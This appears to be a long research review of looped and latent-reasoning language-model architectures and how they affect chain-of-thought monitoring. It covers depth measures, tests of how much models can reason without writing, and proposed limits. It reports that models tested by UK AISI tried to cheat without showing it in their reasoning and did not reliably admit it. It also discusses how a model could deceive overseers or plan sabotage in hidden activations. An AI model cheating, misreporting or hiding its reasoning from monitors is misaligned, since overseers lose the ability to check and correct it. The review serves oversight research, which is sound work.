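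The comparison fails for designs that pass the final activations from one token to the next. In a looped transformer, the loop ends when the model writes a token, and a long calculation has to continue through the text. Coconut passes the activations on, and so does the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that Raschka discusses, which combines them with the token the model has just written. The hidden path then gets longer with every token, which does not happen when a few layers are added to a conventional model. At 470 operations per pass, the path would exceed 10,000 operations after 22 tokens, and chains of thought often run to thousands of tokens.

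Even if general progress is the larger cause of the decline, there may still be good reason to address architecture. In a post about the AISI report, Taylor gives his personal view that growing capability is the dominant problem for oversight, but adds that there are also more acute risks, which may be easier to prevent. A company is much more likely to decide against a particular kind of recurrence than against making better models.

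### Written reasoning will last by default

Both of these arguments assume that companies will keep moving reasoning out of the text. The Aether post, whose author had spent a year asking people whether they expected this, collects six arguments for such a move and seven against. The author does not take a firm side. The seven arguments against can be combined into a case that text will survive without anyone having to protect it:

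1. Developers can train a transformer on all the tokens of a passage at once, but a model that passes activations from token to token has to take them in order.
2. More computation in each pass also means fewer examples in a training run of a given length.
3. Nearly all training text is in human language, and it already contains reasoning written out in words.
4. Models have to produce human language in the end, so reasoning in another form adds the work of translation.
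5. Developers and customers get practical value from reasoning that they can read.
6. Researchers have worked on recurrent networks for decades without getting them to compete at large scale.

Text has a head start, in other words, and latent reasoning would need a large advantage to overcome it.

The difficulty with training order is the most technical of these, and probably the strongest. When a developer trains on existing text, the network can practise predicting the tenth token and the thousandth at the same time, because all the words are already there. This keeps many chips busy. If the pass for the thousandth token needs the final activations from the 999th, the network has to go through the passage one token at a time. Researchers can partly solve this by limiting how far back the training signal travels through the recurrence, or by training an ordinary transformer first and converting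 it afterwards, as the Coconut researchers did. Neither approach had worked at large scale when the Aether post appeared.

Recurrence could also slow training. Companies rarely train a model for more than about six months, because they want to use newer hardware and methods. If each pass takes twice as long, the network trains on half as many batches of examples in that time. The developer can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size the extra examples add little. To make up for this, a recurrent model would have to learn more from each example.

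The argument from language is that models already learn to reason in words from the millions of worked solutions in their training data. No comparable collection of worked solutions in activations exists, so a developer would have to teach the new form of reasoning almost from nothing, and the retraining could cost more than the model later saves. The gain may also be small if human language already provides concepts close to those a model needs.

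Readable reasoning has uses besides long-term safety. A customer can see why a model misunderstood an instruction and reword the instruction. Companies use reasoning text to train models to follow their rules and, in some cases, monitor what models write to detect misuse. One commenter on the post suggested that readable reasoning could also help make models more capable. A developer could insert a correction partway through a chain of thought, let the model continue, and train on the new version if the result was better. It is unclear how to do that with a list of numbers. The post's author replied that models reasoning in activations might eventually learn to examine their own reasoning too, though this could be much harder.

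The other two arguments against a switch are weaker. The first is an analogy with people, most of whom think partly in words and find it useful to write things down. But the other side uses the same analogy, citing Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking and people who report no inner voice. The second is that companies may keep readable reasoning because it is safer. The author doubts that they would keep it for long if latent reasoning turned out to be far more capable, although the position paper offers some hope that they would.

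The most familiar argument for a switch is that text has limited capacity. Another is that training could find better ways of combining many steps if the whole procedure were stored in the parameters instead of spread over many tokens. A third is that a model able to reason in both text and activations can do everything a text-only model can, and can use activations whenever they are more efficient. This is true in principle, but it is little evidence that a developer can train such a model at a reasonable price. The post counts at least ten papers on recurrent language models in a single year, which is some evidence that this may become possible.

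The growth of reinforcement learning is a more serious challenge, because it weakens the strongest argument for text. Until recently, according to the post, companies used about a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for everything that followed. When xAI announced Grok 4 in 2025, it seemed to have used about as much for each. During reinforcement learning, a model has to produce its attempts one token at a time anyway, so recurrence reduces efficiency much less than it does in pretraining. The larger the share of its training compute a company uses for reinforcement learning, the less efficiency it loses by passing activations along.

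The argument about training order also gives little reason to expect developers to avoid looped transformers. A network can still process a whole passage at once if every token goes through the first loop, then every token through the second, and so on. Each loop adds time, but the network doesn't have to process the tokens in order. The strongest reason to expect models to keep reasoning in text therefore applies to recurrence between tokens, which would threaten legibility most, but hardly applies to looping, the design OpenAI reportedly used.

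If that report is correct, the claim that recurrence has never worked at scale also needs updating, although Astra would not count as reasoning in neuralese under the post's definition. Pachocki puts Astra's depth at no more than twice GPT-4's, in which case Astra could reach 10,000 operations only if GPT-4 was more than ten times as deep as Qwen3-235B.

The Aether post was slightly more optimistic about text than a prediction market that gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would primarily use it. But the post does not count a written language that drifts into an alien dialect as neuralese, so companies could keep their models reasoning in text, as this argument predicts, and still find the text increasingly hard to understand.

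### Readable text was never a sound basis for safety

Some researchers would worry less about keeping text readable and more about finding something to replace it. Their reasons would hold even if companies never adopted latent reasoning:

1. A chain of thought can look harmless while the model does the harmful part of its reasoning in activations.
2. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and better models can do more without writing.
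3. Better models are also more likely to realise that someone is reading, and more able to control what they write.
4. Written reasoning therefore becomes weaker evidence as models become more dangerous.
5. Efforts to preserve it may rule out ways of training models that would make them safer.

On this view, researchers should put most of their effort into methods that will still work when the text doesn't.

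Korbak and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a chain of thought with no signs of trouble could create a false sense of security when the task didn't require one. They expect agents to get more authority over important systems, where a single action might do great harm without much planning. They also find it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models much better aligned, an opportunity a company would miss if it had promised never to do so. But they treat these as reasons to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with other methods, and they still recommend investing in it.

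Many of the experts in the AISI report come closer to the full position. Taylor and colleagues report that these experts thought training models to support oversight could become central to oversight as models need written reasoning less. For example, a developer might train a model to confess when it has broken a rule, or to be better at monitoring other models. Other methods focus on what an agent does. In AI control, the developer assumes the agent may be untrustworthy and sets up the system to block suspicious actions, undo them, or have the agent try again. Developers have also started using simple probes of activations in some products.

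UK AISI's tests for cheating give a practical reason to want such methods. AISI reports that every model it tested tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. A monitor that read only the chain would have had little to find in those cases. The models also did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, which weakens the case for relying on their honesty.

The alternatives also have serious problems. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions and controlling agents will be enough to prevent harm, how much developers can learn from staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and whether a model that learns to be open during training will stay open in use. A model that has learned to behave well when observed could produce a convincing confession in training and stay silent later. Most of the training methods are at an early stage.

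Researchers also need a way to test whether a replacement works, and they now often use the chain of thought. It can show that a model has recognised a test, or that it is behaving well only because it expects to be checked. Taylor and colleagues also describe it as some of the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers of the need to act. If developers stopped protecting the chain of thought now, they would lose one of their best ways to check the methods meant to replace it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training and use them as independent checks, choosing sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they train on.

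This makes the argument more convincing as a long-term plan than as advice for the next few models. Even if written reasoning is a poor permanent foundation, it can still be the best evidence available while researchers build another. Nobody yet knows how long that will take or how quickly the written reasoning will deteriorate in the meantime.

### The questions that divide them

The disagreement is partly about how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. People who fear new architectures assume that dangerous plans take too many steps for an ordinary transformer's forward pass. If such plans require thousands of dependent steps, the transformer's limit on depth is worth defending, but keeping it protects less than they think if a conventional model can already plan serious sabotage without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial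 depth* offers companies a way to measure this limit and tell outsiders how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. The measure is a proxy, because a model may not have learned to use all the depth it has.

Whether companies adopt latent reasoning will also depend on how much it improves large models. If it brings no advantage at that scale, companies will keep using text even without an agreement. If the advantage is very large, a voluntary agreement to give it up may not survive competition. An agreement has the best chance of making a difference when the gain is tempting but small enough for companies to forgo. Measuring that gain fairly requires accounting for computation, since a looped model does more computing for each token than an unlooped model with the same parameters.

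Pachocki's explanation depends on how training changes chains of thought. If they become less informative in conventional transformers as developers increase pretraining and reinforcement learning, an agreement about architecture would leave the main cause in place. If they stay informative unless developers grade them or change the design, companies have more control over the outcome than he suggests. Testing one model at several points during training would be more useful than comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

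All of this would matter less if people could read a model's activations instead of its chain of thought. A looped model would be far less alarming if its developer could recover the intermediate steps of a plan from inside the loop. Other things being equal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability methods can provide a similar level of insight. Anyone who thinks those methods are close has less reason to accept a slower or weaker model to keep its reasoning in readable text.

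A company might keep its models readable if this took only a few percent more computing power, even if it wasn't sure whether architecture or training was the greater threat. If the extra computing power grew with every generation of models, it would be much harder to accept, especially if competitors weren't using it.

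## How much a model can work out without writing it down

The case against looped and latent designs depends on the assumption that an ordinary model soon runs out of steps and has to write something down. Researchers can check this by working out from a model's design the longest calculation that fits between one piece of readable text and the next, which puts an upper limit on how many steps the model can take. They can also test how much the model has learned to do within that limit by giving it problems and stopping it from reasoning in writing.

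### Counting steps in a network

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, breaks a network into elementary operations that each take one or two numbers. These operations form a circuit, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one uses the result of the one before. The paper doesn't count layers, which would be simpler, because engineers have no agreed definition of a layer. For example, they could treat the rescaling of a layer's numbers as a separate layer or as part of the layer before.

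Operations that can happen at the same time together count as one step of depth. The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by four weights at once (one step) and applies a simple function to each result (one step). Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function again (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition. The network performs 47 operations, but its depth is only 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

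Many circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest of them. A company therefore can't change the figure by rearranging its code. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because a table listing the right output for every possible input would be fairly shallow but enormous. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Someone has found a circuit of that depth, but a shallower one may exist.

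Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit between readable points. In an ordinary model, that path spans a single forward pass, while in a latent-reasoning model it spans all the passes between one readable output and the next. If a model keeps activations in a permanent memory and builds on them later, the model's size does not limit the depth.

Sparse expert layers seem harmless by this measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates upper bounds automatically, and it gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters per token. The bound for Gemma 3 12B, a conventional Google model of about the same active size, was 11,268. The calculation for the expert model assumed a much shorter text, but by the researchers' formula for Gemma, this explains only about 130 steps of the difference. The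 expert model's bound is probably lower mainly because it had only 28 layers.

### Which outputs count as readable

The result depends heavily on what people count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given output, or looking at what training rewarded that output for. In September 2026, Redwood Research turned the second idea into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. An output counts as readable text if it meets these conditions:

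1. The network first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
2. The developer hasn't added outputs that have no such meaning.
3. The developer hasn't changed the model so that it uses its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
4. Training doesn't treat the output as a set of adjustable numbers, calculating how a slight change in them would help the steps that follow.

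Redwood thinks the last condition probably follows from the others, but lists it separately because that sort of training could easily make an output lose its human meaning.

Coconut fails the test because it feeds its own activations back in place of words. Models that reason in newly invented tokens or feed back a blend of several possible words also fail. Without the third condition, a developer could pass the test by having a latent-reasoning model translate its activations into long passages of English after each step and turn the passages back into activations before the next. If the passages preserved nearly all the information in the activations, the model would still be reasoning in activations, and the English might mean nothing to a reader.

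Redwood also counts steps differently from DeepMind. It counts any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, which often combines several of DeepMind's steps. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model that both groups worked through by hand, DeepMind's bound is 4,490 and Redwood's is 1,954. Figures from the two scales therefore can't be compared. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 doesn't follow this recommendation.

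### The formula and what loops do to it

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the network carries at each position in the text, and the sequence length is the number of tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, which takes 13 rounds for 8,192 (2¹³) numbers. Each layer does four large sums one after another, each with a length that grows with the hidden size, and a fifth over all the tokens so far. The 17 covers seven rounds for a smaller sum inside the attention step, two extra rounds because one of the four large sums is four times as long as the others, and eight steps for everything else.

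A hypothetical model with 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 processes a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens. Each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. The table shows what happens when a developer loops the whole network or lets it reason in activations.

| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Looped three times | 3 × 5,160 | 15,480 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

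The number of layers matters far more than the other dimensions. Doubling the hidden size would raise the conventional model's depth only to 5,400, and doubling the length of the text would raise it to 5,220.

According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. With three loops, the hypothetical model would stay just within the range of open models, and a fourth would take it above that range. With a thousand latent steps, its depth would be about 300 times the open-model maximum, a gap that no reasonable adjustment to the measure could eliminate.

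But the 17,000 figure makes looping look more normal than it is. A conventional model with the same dimensions would need almost 200 layers to reach it. Redwood describes two open models with unusually high depth for their number of layers. One is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which runs a routine twice in each of its 61 layers to rescale 16 numbers repeatedly. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200, the largest part of the model's depth. The routine has no learned parameters and handles too few numbers to do any dangerous reasoning, so Redwood calls this result a flaw in its definition of depth. The other model, Kimi-K3, has a form of attention that normally carries a running summary from token to token in activations. Redwood considers its higher depth a real concern, but probably a smaller one than the same depth from ordinary layers.

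Looping could also increase depth much faster than the usual trend. Redwood finds that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and take about five and a half years to triple. A developer with a suitable design could triple it by adding two loops. Redwood thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still be within Pachocki's factor of two.

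Multiplying by the number of loops assumes that the hidden calculation ends with each token. Maarten Baert describes an exception in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026). Normally each layer reads only the activations that the same layer stored for earlier tokens, but a looped model could save memory by sharing storage between loops. In Baert's example, a model runs ten loops per token with room to store five, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the model moves to the next token, its first loop reads what the sixth loop stored for the previous token. The calculation can then continue from token to token, even if the tokens are filler.

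In its November revision, Redwood agrees that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Nothing public shows that Astra shares storage this way. But Baert points out that OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether its figure covers one token or a whole answer.

### What a depth figure misses

Companies can calculate Redwood's figure before training, so it doesn't reflect whether the model's chain of thought is legible afterwards. Reinforcement learning could turn the text into gibberish without raising the model's depth. Redwood considered requiring the text to stay legible but tentatively decided that this was probably a bad idea, because it would give companies a reason to train their models to write clean English whether or not it reflected the reasoning.

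The measure is also lenient toward some text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it over several rounds. Each draft counts as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens. Redwood suspects that people would find the drafts much harder to follow than a chain of thought, because the model could change any part of the text in any round.

Depth also fails to capture changes in how models communicate with each other. Suppose a company runs a large group of latent-reasoning agents that send each other messages in English, then has them exchange activations instead. Their depth may not change much, because it depends only on the longest chain of hidden steps, which was already very long. But people would no longer be able to read any of the messages. Redwood suggests also tracking the total computation that models do together without readable text in between. It warns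 that companies may find it very easy to switch from English to activations once they have latent-reasoning models.

Finally, a developer can train a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps, without changing the model's depth. Only tests can detect this change.

### What models can do when they can't write

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions covering maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects. Instructions and output format limits kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The paper estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

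GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain of thought was about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slowest rate in that interval, it would reach almost ten minutes by 2030.

These figures depend partly on estimates of how long people take to answer the questions. Ward and colleagues had human timings for some sets of questions and ran small trials for others, but for the rest they used estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7. The growth looked much the same when they kept only questions with measured times, left out any single model, or looked at each subject separately. Doubling times for individual subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

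They also measured difficulty without relying on human timings. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could do about 1,500 tokens' worth of reasoning without writing any of it down, and that amount had doubled every 437 days. The confidence interval was narrower, from 341 to 571 days, but it didn't include uncertainty in the token counts.

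The three-minute estimate could be too low, because reasoning models usually write out their reasoning before answering and might do better at answering immediately with training or different instructions. It could also overstate how much reasoning they can do, because some questions test recall, and a person may take minutes to look up or work out a fact that a model has memorized. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a plan that has to work the first time.

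Three minutes of human work also doesn't correspond to any particular number of dependent steps, since a network can do in parallel much of what a person does in sequence. Models can therefore get better at answering without written reasoning even if they don't get deeper, and they seem to have done so. Redwood finds little growth in the depth of open models in recent years, while the time horizon has kept doubling about once a year. This supports Pachocki's view that better training alone can reduce a model's need for written reasoning.

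More layers still appear to help. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post by the Aether post's author, who also worked on the time-horizon study, reports that a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The author isn't very confident in the exact figure, because the experiments on open models had several confounders. For example, models with more layers usually have more parameters, and a developer's newer models may be both deeper and better trained. The author also expects an extra loop to help less than extra layers, since a loop reuses the same parameters.

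Models that can use a chain of thought have improved about twice as fast. The evaluation organisation METR found that their time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. This is encouraging for monitoring, since models still get much of their ability from reasoning that a monitor can see.

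Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to work out whether it is being tested, but they doubt it is enough to plan a long campaign to gain power. With 25 minutes, a model could do much more to undermine oversight. The study measures what models can do without writing, not how much reasoning they actually hide.

The study came out before Astra, but Baert informally tested OpenAI models, including Astra. He gave them randomly generated series of small calculations, in which each line used the results of earlier lines, and asked only for the final number. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle series about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. However, Astra could sometimes predict the answer from statistical patterns without doing every step. Baert then wrote two versions that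 made the most obvious shortcuts useless. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

This is one person's experiment, and better training could explain the result just as well as a new architecture could. The result fits AISI's results on maths problems. It also shows why a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is limited reassurance, because Astra's ability to calculate without writing has grown by much more than twofold.

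### How much hidden depth is too much

A company that wanted to limit hidden reasoning would need to know what limit to set. The best-known proposed threshold is Fabien Roger's 100,000 heavy operations. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?*, he counts four such operations per layer, so GPT-3 performs about 400 in a forward pass.

The time-horizon results suggest that Roger's comparison with the brain is a poor guide to what a network can do. Roger calculates that a person can go through 100,000 steps in a hundred seconds if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond to a signal. GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people three minutes, and if Redwood is right about the likely depth of closed models, it does so in fewer than 2,000 heavy operations. So few are enough because each operation processes an enormous number of values at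 once.

Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks the threshold is far too high. In a statement quoted in the post on Astra's architecture, he says he has consulted experts in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what circuits of limited size and depth can compute. They told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He compares it to a company saying it monitors its models' chains of thought but not reporting how often the monitor is wrong.

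The post assumes that Irving means hundreds of layers, and calls his general point plausible. The mathematics gives his point some support. There are proofs that transformers need a chain of thought for certain problems, but as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, these proofs are about what happens as the input keeps getting longer. They don't show that any particular task, such as planning an act of sabotage, is too hard for a network with 60 layers. However, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained failed once the task needed too many steps, so a limit on depth can matter in practice. Nobody has shown that such a limit rules out the kinds of reasoning people are worried about.

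Roger wrote his definition for a forecasting question about whether future AI systems would mainly think in text. It allows text that doesn't faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, which would make little sense in a safety standard. Irving's criticism applies more strongly to anyone who uses such a number to argue that a particular model is safe. The post's guess is that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could not work out a reliable way to deceive its overseers without writing, but that one ten or twenty times as deep might. GPT-4's depth isn't public, but twenty times GPT-3's would be only 8,000 heavy operations, less than a tenth of Roger's limit.

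*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes instead a taboo on any design that feeds activations back into the model without turning them into text, however shallow the design is. The author concedes that 128 layers looped eight times should be no harder to monitor than 1,024 ordinary layers, and that most technical experts prefer a threshold. But nobody has agreed on a number, and companies keep their number of layers secret, so no company could be shown to have crossed a threshold. The post compares the proposed taboo to the one on nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear bombs are weaker than the largest conventional ones, but countries would find it hard to agree on any other place to draw the line.

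A simple ban would be easier to explain, but it would forbid two loops through 30 layers while allowing 60 ordinary layers, which have the same depth. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat models like Kimi-K3, which pass activations from token to token but whose results a much shallower calculation could reproduce. A depth limit handles these cases better if companies disclose the figures, as Redwood has separately proposed.

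Looped models could help researchers find a sensible number. A developer could run the same model with one, two, four and eight loops and measure its time horizon without a chain of thought at each setting. This would separate the effect of depth from the effects of parameters and training data much better than comparing different models does. It would also show whether extra loops eventually stop helping, which the post on Astra's architecture lists as an open question.

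## Whether looped and latent reasoning pays at large scale

An extra loop lets a model do more computation before it writes anything, but the developer has to pay for it. If spending the same money on more layers or more training text produces a better model, companies have little reason to use loops. A fair test compares a looped model with an ordinary one that cost as much to train. Many papers instead compare it with an ordinary model of the same size, which does far less computation, so they overstate the gains from looping.

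The designs also differ in how far they carry hidden activations. A looped transformer reapplies layers within a single token, while Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer pass activations from one token to the next. Two other designs feed back only tokens. In an abstract chain of thought, the model reasons in new tokens that have no meaning in any human language, and in text diffusion, it repeatedly revises a draft.

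### Looping over depth

Huginn, the experimental model with a four-layer loop mentioned earlier, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*). The first two layers turn the text into activations. The next four form the loop, which starts from random numbers. On each run, these four layers combine their previous output with the output of the first two, so the text keeps influencing the computation. After the last run, the final two layers produce the next token. With 32 runs of the loop, Huginn does 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers' worth of computation.

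The first two attempts to train the looped model failed. In the first, the activations became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop and predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt worked after the researchers changed how the network rescales its activations and lowered the learning rate.

To find out what the loop contributed, the researchers also trained the same network with a single run through the middle layers. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped version solved 9% to 10% of a set of school maths problems, depending on how strictly they marked the answers, and the single-run version solved about 2%. But the looped version, Huginn, needs roughly nine times as much training compute per token as the single-run version, and nearly as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison shows that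 the loop helps, but not whether it is a good use of compute.

Huginn looks less impressive in a rough comparison with other models that takes compute into account. It trained on 800 billion tokens, while OLMo-7B, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion. Multiplying size by text gives 32 × 0.8 = 25.6 for Huginn and 7 × 2.5 = 17.5 for OLMo-7B, so Huginn used almost 50% more compute. The two scored about the same on most general tests. Huginn did far better on the maths problems, at 35% to 42% against 6% to 7%, but its developers had deliberately included a lot of maths and code in its training text. A later version of OLMo-7B, which used less compute than the first, scored 47% on a broad test of knowledge, while Huginn scored 31%.

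Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro's two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. Running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once, so Ouro saves about three quarters of the memory for parameters but little or no computation per token. Its training text also differed from that of its competitors, so the result can't show how much of its ability comes from looping.

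In principle, Ouro can save computation by stopping early. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes the small component that decides when to stop. The developers first trained it with the rest of the model, then froze the rest and trained the component alone to judge whether another loop would help enough to be worth running. However, Raschka found that the released code runs all four loops before choosing which result to use.

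### Looped and ordinary models at equal cost

Repeating a layer takes as much compute as running a new one but adds no parameters. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) suggests that this is why most looped language models use only a few loops. A repeated layer can only apply the facts and methods it already stores, whereas a new layer can store more. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved models' performance on multi-step maths problems but hardly changed how much information they could memorise.

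*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared small models at equal training compute. Looped models did worse than non-looped ones among both conventional and mixture-of-experts models, and among conventional models the gap grew with scale. A looped model scored higher only when it had experts and the non-looped model did not. Its average test score was then only slightly higher, at 37.1 versus 36.9, although it stored about 12% fewer parameters.

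Two larger studies got better results by redesigning the rest of the model around the loop. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with an ordinary 48-layer mixture-of-experts model that used 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. They halved the number of layers and ran each one twice, which kept the computation about the same but halved the memory that training needs for activations. Each chip could then process two passages at a time instead of one, which made training faster. The researchers used the time saved to train a wider network with 27 layers. The resulting model, Loopie, uses 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token.

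They then trained Loopie and their own copy of the original on 800 billion tokens, taking about the same time for each. Loopie was behind for about the first 600 billion tokens, then moved ahead on the average of eight tests and stayed ahead. Smaller Loopie models also beat their ordinary counterparts at four sizes.

Gao and colleagues matched Loopie and the ordinary model on training time, although they call the comparison compute-matched. By their own formula, Loopie does about 42% more computation per token, and it finishes in the same time because it uses the chips more fully. The extra computation may not matter to a company that rents chips by the hour. But Loopie's advantage depends on memory being scarce. On chips with more memory, the ordinary model could also process more text at a time, and Loopie would probably lose some of its lead.

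Part of Loopie's success may come from the order in which it runs its layers. Ouro goes through the whole stack and then starts again at the bottom, whereas Loopie runs layer one twice, then layer two twice, and so on. Gao and colleagues tried both orders in a 6-billion-parameter model. Loopie's order was slightly worse at first but overtook the other after about 1.2 trillion tokens. It also makes the model easier to spread over many chips, because both runs of a layer happen in the same place.

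Raschka describes a stricter test, *SMELT*, from September 2026. *SMELT* ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice and made the network narrower to offset the extra runs. It then added experts until the model had as many parameters as before, and kept the memory needed for earlier tokens about the same. The largest models had 54 billion parameters. *SMELT* estimates, from curves fitted to its results, that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text as well as models without looping. This is the best evidence so far that looping is worthwhile, though the gain is modest at this size.

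The calculation changes if memory is fixed, as it is for a model that has to run on a phone. *Parcae* (2026) held the number of parameters constant and found that the best use of extra training compute was to increase both the loops and the text. By the paper's formula, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. The looped models scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than models that used all the extra compute for more text. But a frontier developer could also build a larger model, an option this comparison excludes.

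### Passing activations from token to token

Coconut, from 2024, was an early attempt to replace a written chain of thought with activations. According to *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Coconut's developers started with problems whose solutions were written out, then replaced the written steps with activations fed back into the model, a few steps at a time from the first, until none remained. The original experiments used GPT-2, a small model even then, but *Do Latent Tokens Think?* applied the same training to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

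The main attraction of latent reasoning is that the model doesn't have to choose one line of reasoning, as it does in a written chain. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) reports that Coconut's activations could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model could explore several paths. This may explain why Coconut did well on a logic test but lost accuracy on elementary maths, which involves less search. The paper left using the method in pretraining to later research.

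This kind of recurrence slows pretraining, because the network can no longer process a whole passage at once. A passage of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 runs, one after another.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a much cheaper approximation. When their model is in use, it takes the final activations from the previous token, combines them with the token it has just written, and feeds the result into the first layer. This adds less than 1% to the cost of each token. Training works differently:

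1. The network processes the whole passage in the ordinary way, all tokens at once.
2. The program moves each token's final activations one place to the right and combines them with the token there.
3. The network processes the whole passage again, still all at once, so each token now benefits from what the network worked out about the one before.
4. A third run extends this to the token before that.

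Wang and colleagues used one run for 75% of the training, two runs for 22% and three for 3%. Training therefore took 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 times as much compute as ordinary training. Without the few batches that used three runs, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training, but with them it stayed stable for hundreds of tokens.

Their models had a billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 200 billion tokens solved 68% of the school maths problems, compared with 63% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. It also came within a point of an ordinary model pretrained on twice as much text, on these problems and three other sets of maths and coding problems. It needed about a quarter less training compute than that model, counting all the extra runs, including those during fine-tuning. This is a larger gain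 than *SMELT*'s, but from a much smaller model, and gains in this field often shrink as models grow.

The method probably doesn't teach a model to carry out long hidden calculations, because three runs only train it to pass information along for two tokens. But before fine-tuning, and without worked examples, the model often solved problems with shorter written reasoning when the feedback was on. The effect was weaker after fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues suspect is because the model had been imitating solutions written without feedback. They suggest that training the model on its own attempts might keep the reasoning short, but they haven't tried it.

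Other groups are working on the same idea. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) feeds the previous token's final activations into the network at several points, which adds about 5% to the parameter count but still runs the network only once per token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes on what individual layers produced for the previous token, so early layers can use results that normally wouldn't reach them.

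### What reinforcement learning changes

The slow pretraining matters less as companies shift compute to reinforcement learning, where a model writes its attempts one token at a time anyway. But feedback can still slow reinforcement learning, because after a model has written its attempts, the developer often has to calculate how likely a slightly newer version of the model would be to write the same text. An ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of an attempt at once. Wang and colleagues explain that a model with feedback has to process them in order, because the newer version needs its own activations for every earlier token.

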